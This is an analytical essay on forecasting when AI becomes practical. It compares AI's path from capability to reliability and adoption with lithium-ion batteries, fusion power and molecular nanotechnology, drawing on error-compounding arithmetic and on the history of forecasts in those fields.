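# Does AI Follow Engineering Timelines? Why Forecasts of Practical AI Diverge

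## What an engineering timeline is and how AI might depart from it

An engineering timeline is the path of a technology from proof of principle (the first demonstration that an effect or method works) through prototype and pilot to routine use, with a forecast date for each stage. Artificial intelligence (AI) has many proofs of principle, but forecasters differ by decades over when it will be practical, meaning that it does a stated job at an acceptable cost, with failures rare and mild enough to tolerate. They disagree partly about AI itself and partly about whether the history of other technologies, from batteries to reactors, is a useful guide to how AI will develop.

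### From demonstration to routine use

Engineers usually use technology readiness levels to place a technology on this path. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974, with seven levels that were not formally defined until 1989. NASA expanded the scale to nine levels in the 1990s, and industry adopted it.

Levels 1 to 3 of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* cover the science, in which researchers report a basic principle, formulate an application and confirm the critical function by experiment. Engineers test components in the laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5. They run a prototype in operational conditions at levels 6 and 7. At level 8 the finished system has passed its qualification tests, and at level 9 it has completed a real mission.

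To leave any level from 4 to 8, a team must document test results that agree with analytical predictions. The scale therefore depends on engineers being able to predict how the technology should behave. It also contains no dates, and it ends at successful operation, so it covers most of what matters for a space probe but leaves out most of what happens to a consumer product.

The lithium-ion battery is an ordinary example. M. Stanley Whittingham, working with Exxon, demonstrated a rechargeable lithium cell in 1976. One test version went through 1,100 light charge cycles without significant loss, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019). The principle worked, but repeated charging grew whiskers of metallic lithium that could reach the opposite electrode and short-circuit the cell. According to the Academy's popular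 account, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), the fire brigade had to put out several fires and eventually threatened to make the laboratory pay for the special chemicals. Commercial development of the battery more or less stopped.

To solve the problem, researchers gave up the metallic lithium electrode, accepting a lower voltage for safety, and then needed a better material at the other electrode to restore the voltage. John Goodenough's group at Oxford found one in 1979–80. In 1985 Akira Yoshino's group at the Japanese firm Asahi Kasei found a stable carbon material to replace the lithium metal. Yoshino tested the new cells by dropping a weight on them by remote control, and they did not catch fire. A commercial version went on sale in 1991, 15 years after the first working cell, and much of the delay came from the way that first cell failed.

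### Capability, reliability and diffusion

A forecast that AI "will do" some job by 2030 can refer to three different dates. The capability date is when a system can do the job at least some of the time. The reliability date is when it does the job consistently enough, with failures mild enough, for somebody to depend on it. The diffusion date is when most of the people and organisations that could use it do. Whittingham's cell reached capability in 1976 but was still far from reliability and diffusion.

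Reliability is the hardest of these to define. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from aviation, nuclear power and car making and splits it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence tracks its actual success) and safety (here, a limit on how bad failures get). Its measure of consistency in outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task that the system solves in half its runs scores 0. A task that it always solves scores 1, and so does one that it never solves, because the measure is meant to capture dependability separately from skill.

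They then tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools. Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on a set of general research tasks. However, two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about AI in general, and the newest models broke safety constraints much less often than the older ones.

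Different jobs require different levels of reliability, so the date on which AI becomes reliable enough depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it runs unattended. In aviation, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

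Adoption of a technology can lag its invention by decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of methods from the development of products and from their adoption. It uses the example of electric factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan's slides from the same project, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for methods, trials of how much a product helps its users, and surveys and economic indicators for adoption. A benchmark record is evidence about methods, but people often cite it as evidence about adoption.

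### The arithmetic of many steps

Much of the gap between capability and reliability comes from errors compounding over many steps. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any single failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. For the hundred-step job to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

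Pessimists use this formula to argue that a system that looks nearly perfect on short tests is useless on long jobs, and that each further nine (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%, the "march of nines") means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to support a more optimistic view. If p is the success rate per step, the longest job that a system completes with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of completing the job, that is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999, so an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly register on a short test, makes the feasible job ten times longer.

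Both readings lean on the same assumptions: a constant error rate, independent steps and no repair of mistakes. None of them holds very well.

Sinha and colleagues tested how the error rate changes over a long task. They asked large language models (systems that generate text) to keep a simple running sum, giving them every number they needed but no room to reason before answering. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Accuracy at step 100 was lower than at the start even when the experimenters cleared the history of mistakes, and it fell further when they planted mistakes there. Planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering, and the best of those, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. These are 2025 models on a toy task, but the results show that p can drift within a job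 and that a change of method can stop part of the drift.

Dependence can also help. Imagine a system that never errs on half its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. It still averages 99% per step, yet it completes about 57% of hundred-step jobs, where the simple formula gives 37%, because its failures are concentrated in the jobs it is bad at. Real success rates do seem to depart from the simple formula. Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if the risk of failure per minute of work were constant, the task length a system manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time. The evaluation group METR found it to be only a quarter to a sixth in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

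Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of success against task length cannot establish this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Running the same task repeatedly can help separate these explanations. When Zhao did this with METR's data, he found no evidence of falling risk, and some evidence against it for five leading models in one of two data releases. The paper is a single-author preprint and relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, so the question is still open, which makes it harder to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones.

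Error correction does the most to change the odds of completing a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call to a language model, discarded malformed responses, and sampled answers until one led every rival by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99 and no voting, a million-move run has almost no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to about one in three, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The actual run used a relatively small model and finished without an error.

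The result depends on two conditions. First, someone has to divide the job into steps beforehand, which is easy for a puzzle with a known solution but may be most of the work in, say, a lawsuit. Second, on every step the model has to be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If it gets a step right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of getting that step right to about one in six.

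Polling different models doesn't reliably solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and the errors of more accurate models overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting removes isolated slips, but catching a shared misconception requires an outside check, such as running the code or looking up the statute, and jobs differ enormously in whether an easy one exists.

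### How AI differs from conventional engineering

One reason to expect AI to take longer than other technologies is how developers make it. Engineers design a flight computer to a specification and can calculate much of what it should do, whereas developers train a model on data and find out what it does by testing it. For most of its behaviour, they therefore have no analytical prediction of the sort NASA requires. There is also no accepted theory of how models fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models still performed well when tools timed out or returned errors, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It is hard to think of a theory that would have predicted both findings.

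Without such a theory, passing a test shows how a system behaves under the test's conditions and not much beyond them, and users can type anything. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. They add that much of the knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, so systems may have to learn it on the job, one sector or even one firm at a time.

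This contrast is easy to overstate. Exxon's team learned that its batteries were a fire risk from actual fires. And the Hanoi experiment is conventional engineering in one respect, since it involved measuring a component's error rate and then calculating how much redundancy the whole system needed.

AI might move faster than a typical engineering timeline for several reasons. A battery maker has to build factories, while a software company can copy a trained model to any number of machines and correct all of them in the next update. Experiments can be quick. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours. One model also serves many uses, so building a translation tool, which once took a research programme, is now a small job on top of a language model. And unlike better batteries, better AI may speed up the research that improves it (the research feedback loop).

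These advantages are real, but they help at different stages. Copying makes a product available at once but doesn't change users' habits, and it spreads defects as fast as fixes. Quick experiments require either a simulator or a task where mistakes do little harm, which is true of chess and often of programming, but not of surgery. Generality makes the next application easier to build, but it helps much less with showing that the application is safe to rely on, since good results in translation are not evidence that a system will get drug doses right. If this is right, AI should run ahead of older technologies on capability and lose some of that lead at each later stage, by an amount that varies greatly between jobs.

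### Two ways to forecast

One way to turn all this into a date is to pick a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and see how long they took. Past durations already include the effects of obstacles nobody foresaw, but it is hard to choose the right class. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, and forecast decades. Someone who compares it with consumer software can point to a survey they also cite, in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, against 20% within three years for the personal computer. They reply that, in the same survey, this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Both figures for generative AI are from August 2024. The forecast therefore depends largely on which reference class and which measure the forecaster chooses.

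The choice of starting point matters just as much. The lithium-ion battery reached shops in 1991, 15 years after the first working cell but only six years after the first safe one. A forecaster who applies that history to AI must decide whether today's systems are more like the 1976 cell or the 1985 one, and the history can't settle that question. The answer may well differ from job to job.

The alternative is to model the causes by listing what has to happen, estimating how fast each part is moving and combining the estimates. Suppose a job needs the error rate per step to fall from 1% to 0.01%. If errors halve every year, that takes between six and seven years. If they halve every four months, it takes a little over two. Such a model can include a cause that no past technology had, such as AI doing AI research, which a forecast based on a reference class has to leave out. But it includes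 only the obstacles its maker thought of, so a model of the Exxon battery based on voltage and capacity would have left out the whiskers.

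## Fusion power: known physics and slipping dates

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, merges two light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Physicists achieved it on a small scale in the 1930s and in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s, and nobody disputes the laws behind it. Yet no power plant runs on it. People have long joked that fusion is 30 years away and always will be, and some now make the same joke about AI.

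### What a power plant needs beyond the reaction

Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to reach roughly 100 to 150 million degrees Celsius, according to The New Indian Express. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber, uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma off its walls. Another approach uses lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart. Either way, the plasma must be dense enough, and stay hot for long enough, to release more energy than it took to heat.

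Physicists measure this by the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that went into the fuel. According to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, once got 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.67. ITER, a much larger tokamak that an international consortium is building in France, is meant to get 500 megawatts from 50, a Q of 10.

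Q doesn't account for energy lost elsewhere in the plant. Suppose a fraction *a* of the electricity the plant uses reaches the fuel, the fuel releases Q times that energy, and turbines convert a fraction *b* of the released energy into electricity. The plant has surplus electricity to sell only if *a* × Q × *b* is greater than 1.

In April 2025, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.1 at the target. But the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity for a shot in 2022, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If the 2025 shot used as much, only 0.5% of the electricity reached the target, and the shot returned about 2% of the electricity as heat. With turbines that convert 40% of heat to electricity,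 the facility would need a target gain of about 500 to break even.

That estimate is rough. Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, says the lasers consume about 100 times the energy they deliver, not 200, which would halve the required gain. The estimate is also a bit unfair to NIF, which the US government built for nuclear weapons research, not for electrical efficiency. Lasers that delivered 10% of the energy they consumed would need a gain of only 25. Still, a headline about "net energy" from NIF refers only to the energy balance at the target.

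A plant would also have to reach ignition far more often than NIF does. NIF first reached ignition, a self-sustaining burn that releases more energy than the lasers delivered, in 2022, and did so for the 11th time in June 2026. Becker estimates that a plant of ordinary size using this method would have to fire about once a second for years. At that rate, 8.6 megajoules a shot would produce only 8.6 megawatts of heat, so each shot would have to yield more than a hundred times as much. Brunton (2026), the facility's director, reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary cut in laser energy to 1.9 megajoules. With enough funding, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules would begin operating in 2032, and he expects it to yield more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy.

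A power plant must also capture the energy that fusion releases. Most of the energy of deuterium-tritium fusion leaves as neutrons, which magnets can't steer. A "blanket" around the chamber has to absorb them, carry the heat to a turbine and breed tritium, which is scarce in nature, from lithium. Becker notes that nobody has built a full-scale blanket, and that no facility exists to test whether materials can withstand years of neutrons inside a reactor. No machine has combined long operation with gain, let alone added a blanket. France's WEST tokamak kept a hydrogen plasma going for 22 minutes in 2025, while NIF gets its gain from laser pulses a few nanoseconds long.

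### Forty years of forecasts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated the wait in years. They took the midpoint of any range, separated estimates for a first demonstration plant from those for a commercial one, and fitted curves to each set. Their conclusion gives the wait at four dates, ten years apart, and these figures match their curve for a demonstration plant. The last column here adds the wait to the year.

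| Year of forecast (approx.) | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

(The curve fits slightly better if the years are 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which would make each date a year earlier.)

In the first decade, the expected date slipped by 19 years, nearly two years for every year that passed. In the second, it slipped by about ten years, or one year per year, as in the joke. After 2013 it stayed the same for ten years, which would be a notable change for fusion if the data are good enough to support it.

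The data barely support this conclusion. The collection contains only one remark from before 2000 about a demonstration plant, in a 1989 paper that put it 10 or 20 years away, so the first row of the table relies heavily on one document. The collection also counts jokes as forecasts. For example, a 2011 book that set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away was recorded as predicting 50 years. Some of the recent optimism comes from start-ups' own targets. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that such remarks are often opinion rather than assessment. Takeda is also chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, so he has a stake in the answer.

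The paper also claims a steady improvement over the whole period. According to its table of results, the expected wait shortened by 0.25 years per calendar year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. The text reverses these figures at one point, apparently by mistake. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17), and under either one the forecast date would still slip, because a date holds only if the wait shortens by a full year every year. A wait that shortens by 0.25 years a year pushes the date back nine months a year. The curved fits, in which optimism falls and then recovers, are significant and summarize the data better.

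In *Fusion power's future* (2022), Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls a pattern worse than the joke, in which the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. Published forecasts only partly fit this pattern. The commercial forecasts in Takeda's collection match it around 2001, when the programmes were about 50 years old and the fitted wait peaked at 53 years, but the wait has since shortened as the programmes have continued to age.

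Individual projects have slipped too. NIF's operators first aimed for ignition in 2010, then in 2012. Fumento gives 2023 as an early date for full fusion at ITER and 2035 as a revised date. Deuterium-tritium operation is now scheduled to start in 2039. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it would build a test version of a compact reactor in a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within five more. By 2017 the company had got little further than an experiment in confining ions.

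Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2016 a US Department of Energy report said it was unclear whether NIF could ever reach ignition in its current configuration. NIF reached ignition six years later. Fumento's essay, published in the meantime, quotes a journalist who had called the facility the "fattest white elephant of all time". That judgement looks mistaken about the physics, though his prediction that laser fusion would never deliver commercial electricity has not been disproved.

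All of these forecasters knew the same laws of physics, but they couldn't calculate well enough how a particular plasma or pellet would behave in a particular machine. Tammy Ma, one of NIF's leading scientists, told Becker in 2025 that she disagreed with people who call fusion "just an engineering problem", because her facility did not get ignition every time.

### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

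Fusion researchers usually defend their missed dates by saying that governments never paid for the schedule. We can examine this claim using an unusually explicit forecast from the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of effort, called Logics, and gave a separate date for a demonstration reactor under each except the lowest.

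| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | none given |
| II. Moderate expansion | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logics II to IV have nearly the same total cost, though the slower plans cost slightly more because the laboratories have to run for longer. The faster plans need more money in their most expensive year, rising from about $0.86 billion under Logic II to $1.33 billion under Logic IV.

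Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that funding surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s. The programme then stagnated for twenty years at a "sub-critical" level. In a 1980 law, Congress had set a national goal of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century. By the mid-1990s the target was about 2025, and the US programme gave that up too because the budget increases it required had become unrealistic.

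So it is unfair to cite 1998 as a failed prediction, because the planners made that date conditional on funding. They also said that a practical system might never be built at the lowest level of effort. Scoring fusion forecasts without checking their conditions makes the forecasters look worse than they were.

The money might not have worked, because the same plan also depended on results that nobody had yet. With funding fixed at Logic III, the date for a tokamak was 1995 if the experiments went well, 1998 in the reference case and 2005 in the pessimistic one. If the physics and the engineering both turned out badly, the plan gave no date and called for a reassessment in 1982. Technical results could therefore move the date by ten years at the same level of funding, compared with the 12 years between Logics II and IV. The planners also ran the programme whose budget was under discussion,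 so they had a reason to present a date as something money could buy.

Projects that did get money provide better evidence. NIF's cost rose from a projected $1 billion to at least $4 billion, and its operators still reached ignition a decade after their revised target. ITER's estimated cost had quadrupled to 20 billion euros by 2017 while its schedule slipped. Both had trouble with construction and management as well as physics, so they don't prove that the 1976 dates were unachievable, but they make it hard to believe that a shortage of money explains all of the delay. Governments also cut funding for research that disappoints them or that cheap oil makes less urgent, so a graph of budgets beside results can't separate cause from effect.

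Underfunding probably accounts for a good part of fusion's delay, but nobody knows how much. Money has been far easier to get for AI, so forecasters can't apply the length of fusion's delay to AI without accounting for the difference in funding.

### Fusion in late 2026

Fusion is no longer so short of money either. Private fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than the $3.3 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by TechSpot. More than 50 such companies now exist. The next few years will therefore test the underfunding argument again, with different machines.

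Helion, a US company whose backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has the most ambitious dates. In 2021 it said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity (more than the machine consumes) in 2024, but Polaris did not do so. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion's website no longer included a prediction that its first plant would produce electricity by 2028. The company now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and an executive has said that the plant will not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion has also changed its goal for Polaris from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced.

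Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas argued that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner argued that Helion probably overestimates how much hotter than the surrounding electrons the fuel can stay. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the fuel cools. The company publishes less about its research than its competitors, so outsiders have trouble judging who is right.

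Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, has followed a more conventional engineering timeline. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, which uses much the same physics as ITER but has stronger magnets, so it can be smaller. Reviewers worried most about whether the magnets could be made to work, so the company started with them and tested a large prototype in 2021. In 2025 it expected to complete SPARC in 2026. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the company in August, said operation would begin "in coming months". SPARC is designed to reach a Q above 10, well above the first goal of 1.

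SPARC is only a demonstration. It has no blanket, and Becker reports that it can run for only about 30 seconds at a time before heat would overwhelm its magnets. A power plant called ARC is to follow. The company's chief science officer told Becker in 2025 that no physical principle prevented commercial fusion within ten years, or by about 2035. That claim addresses only the physics, while the delays of the past 50 years had other causes.

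Experts outside the companies mostly expect a longer wait. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, thinks experimental machines will produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, from which "you cannot sell anything". Alberto Loarte, head of ITER's science division, says fusion experiments have always taken 10 to 15 years after starting up to get near their best performance. If SPARC follows that pattern, it will reach its peak around 2040. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident of a pilot plant with a net surplus by the late 2030s, followed by about ten years of testing and a commercial reactor around mid-century. These experts work for large public programmes that compete with the start-ups, and they could be wrong about smaller machines. But they base their forecasts on the field's history,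 and companies looking for investors have a reason to name an earlier date.

Widespread deployment would take additional time. Nautilus' *When will fusion energy light our homes* includes an estimate that it would take about 50 years to go from the first working reactor to hundreds of them. The reasoning is that investors will fund only as much factory capacity as is needed to replace old plants once the market is full. If a plant lasts 40 years, factories of that size build a fortieth of the final fleet each year and need 40 years to complete it. Trained AI models don't have this constraint because companies can copy them.

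### Is AGI at least as far away?

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be no closer than commercial fusion and is probably further off. The post doesn't define AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It says that scientists fully understand the laws behind fusion, agree that its blueprint will work and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. It says that AGI has no agreed laws, that existing blueprints are generally expected to fail at any scale, and that the largest projects cost tens of millions. The post argues that anyone given only these descriptions, without the technologies' names, would expect fusion to arrive sooner.

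The post's premise about money is out of date, because large technology companies now spend more on AI computing in a year than ITER will cost in total. Even when the post appeared, a commenter objected that ITER's cost should be compared with the whole field's spending on hardware over several years, not the cost of training one model.

The premise about blueprints is ambiguous. Another objection was that scientists don't agree that tokamaks will provide useful energy. The author answered that about 99% of experts would accept that a tokamak can reach a Q above 1. These claims can both be true, and most of this section has described the gap between reaching a Q above 1 and providing useful energy.

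Fusion's record counts against the remaining premise, about known laws. The planners of 1976 understood the laws of fusion, but their reference date was still decades too early, however much of the error was due to the budget. One commenter pointed out that known laws mainly show how hard a problem is and which approaches to rule out. Without them, a problem could turn out to be harder or easier than it looks. The lack of a theory of intelligence is therefore a reason for wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but not by itself a reason to expect it late.

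Another reply on the page is that AGI may be more like a bomb than a reactor. Physicists achieved uncontrolled fusion within a few years of setting out to do it, but controlled fusion has taken generations. On this view, AGI doesn't require a similarly delicate balance, because once it exists it keeps itself going. This is a fair point about capability, but it is much less reassuring as a forecast of practical AI, because people who want to hand over a job to a system want one that is controlled, like a reactor. If the analogy holds at all, it suggests that a powerful system could arrive well before a dependable one.

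The more important differences between fusion and AI are economic. A fusion machine that returns 90% of the electricity it uses has nothing to sell, whereas an AI agent that completes 90% of its tasks can already be useful under supervision. Revenue from imperfect products can pay for better ones, so AI developers don't depend on long-term government support as fusion did. AI as a whole also has no single break-even point, but jobs that an agent must do unattended do have one, and for those the comparison with fusion partly holds.

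Speed of iteration matters too. Turchi says people used to tell the 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He attributes that success to frequent tests with a short turnaround, and fears that fusion machines are too large and expensive to allow them. The 1976 plan allotted about six years to each of the next two big tokamaks before the demonstration reactor. AI developers can run many experiments in six years, so in this respect AI resembles electric propulsion more than fusion, at least where a failed test does no harm.

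Fusion has a defined target, unlike AGI. An electricity meter can settle whether a plant produces a surplus, so when Helion replaced "net electricity" with a weaker goal, outsiders could see what had changed. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025), a blog essay that applies the fusion joke to AGI, says that no one really knows what AGI means. A forecaster can move the date of AGI by decades in either direction just by choosing another definition.

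## Molecular nanotechnology: a design without a way to build it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to manufacture products atom by atom. Its supporters have had detailed designs for more than thirty years but very little hardware. Fusion researchers, by contrast, have built working machines for decades and argue about how far those machines are from a power plant. The nanotechnology case matters for AI because some arguments for nanotechnology resemble arguments that AGI is near.

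### What Drexler proposed

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, published *Engines of Creation*. He argued that all existing manufacturing, from chipping flint to etching silicon, handled atoms in bulk. Even a transistor of the time held trillions of atoms. He expected a new technology to handle atoms and molecules individually, using machines he called assemblers.

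An assembler resembles a tiny factory robot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the book's description, in which a device reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring up small groups of atoms, and an arm moves each group into place, where it bonds on contact. Drexler expected this to be fast because some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second without conveyors or motors. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, doubling their number repeatedly until there were enough to make large products.

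Drexler's main evidence was the living cell. Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, read instructions from a strand of RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies. He took them as proof that people could program molecular machines to build complex molecules. He proposed using proteins as the motors and bearings of the first molecular robot arms. Nobody could yet predict how a protein chain would fold, but Drexler reasonably answered that an engineer only has to design some proteins that fold predictably, while scientists were trying to predict the folding of natural ones.

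The design later moved away from biology. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler's swarms of microscopic assemblers gave way to a factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into products of diamond and sapphire. Cells make neither material, so they were weaker evidence that this version could work than they had been for the protein machines of 1986.

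### The forecasts

MIT Technology Review describes the forecast in Drexler's early books as "a few decades", and later commentators usually give it as 30 years from 1986, or 2016. He made a more specific forecast in *Wired* magazine in 1993, preserved by Elon University. He wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, when a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. Those trends came from industries that were shrinking bulk technology and did not measure progress toward assemblers.

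In 1994 he gave two dates that he called conservative, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. People counting on the benefits should plan on 20 years, and people worried that a competitor would get there first should plan on 10. These are planning assumptions more than predictions, and it is reasonable to use a later date for a hope than for a threat. But both dates have passed, and more than 23 years later the institute conceded that there was no sign that anyone was close, although it saw promising progress towards very limited prototypes.

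Drexler made his boldest forecasts in 1995, when he and six other members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, recorded their predictions. The LessWrong post *a double feature on the extropians* introduces a retrospective on the results. Critics who cite the exercise report that Drexler came last of the seven. He expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. In 1986, however, he had correctly forecast a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when few people imagined one.

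In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025. That was nine years later than Drexler's date of 2016, and Kurzweil was writing 19 years after Drexler's book appeared, so the expected date had slipped by about half a year per year. Fusion's expected date slipped faster than that in its worst decade, but the nanotechnology figure compares two individual forecasters rather than the expectations of a whole field.

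In *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson instead tried to measure progress. He guessed that the field had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, which suggested one to three centuries still to go. At a steady pace, the range is actually about 60 to 240 years. Hanson asked for more expert estimates, understandably, since the field had no agreed unit of progress.

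### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 *Scientific American* article that we would never see Drexler's robots. He called the obstacles "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, he said, a machine would need to hold every atom involved. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too bulky to fit around the reaction and would stick to whatever they held.

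The two men debated this in four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, an assembler would do chemistry without them. It would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held.

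Smalley replied that the enzymes we know work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern industry. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like tool that works without water, he said, Drexler was relying on chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries and should explain it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would replace the solvents and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. For well-chosen reactants, he expected millions of operations a second, as reliable as switching in a digital computer. Redundant parts would handle the remaining errors.

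Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one its designer wants. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

That last point is much better than the one about fingers. Smalley conceded that mechanical chemistry might work sometimes, but questioned how often and for how many reactions. Neither Drexler's calculations nor Smalley's experience as a chemist could settle a question about yields without an experiment. Drexler had also found an awkward remark by Smalley himself, which describes both men fairly well on the evidence so far. Smalley had said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

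### What experimenters have built

For a long time, most of the evidence for mechanical chemistry came from simulations. In 2006, a team including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, longtime advocates of Drexler's approach, used over 100,000 hours of processor time to model a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The simulated tool worked at room temperature and at 80 kelvin, according to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*.

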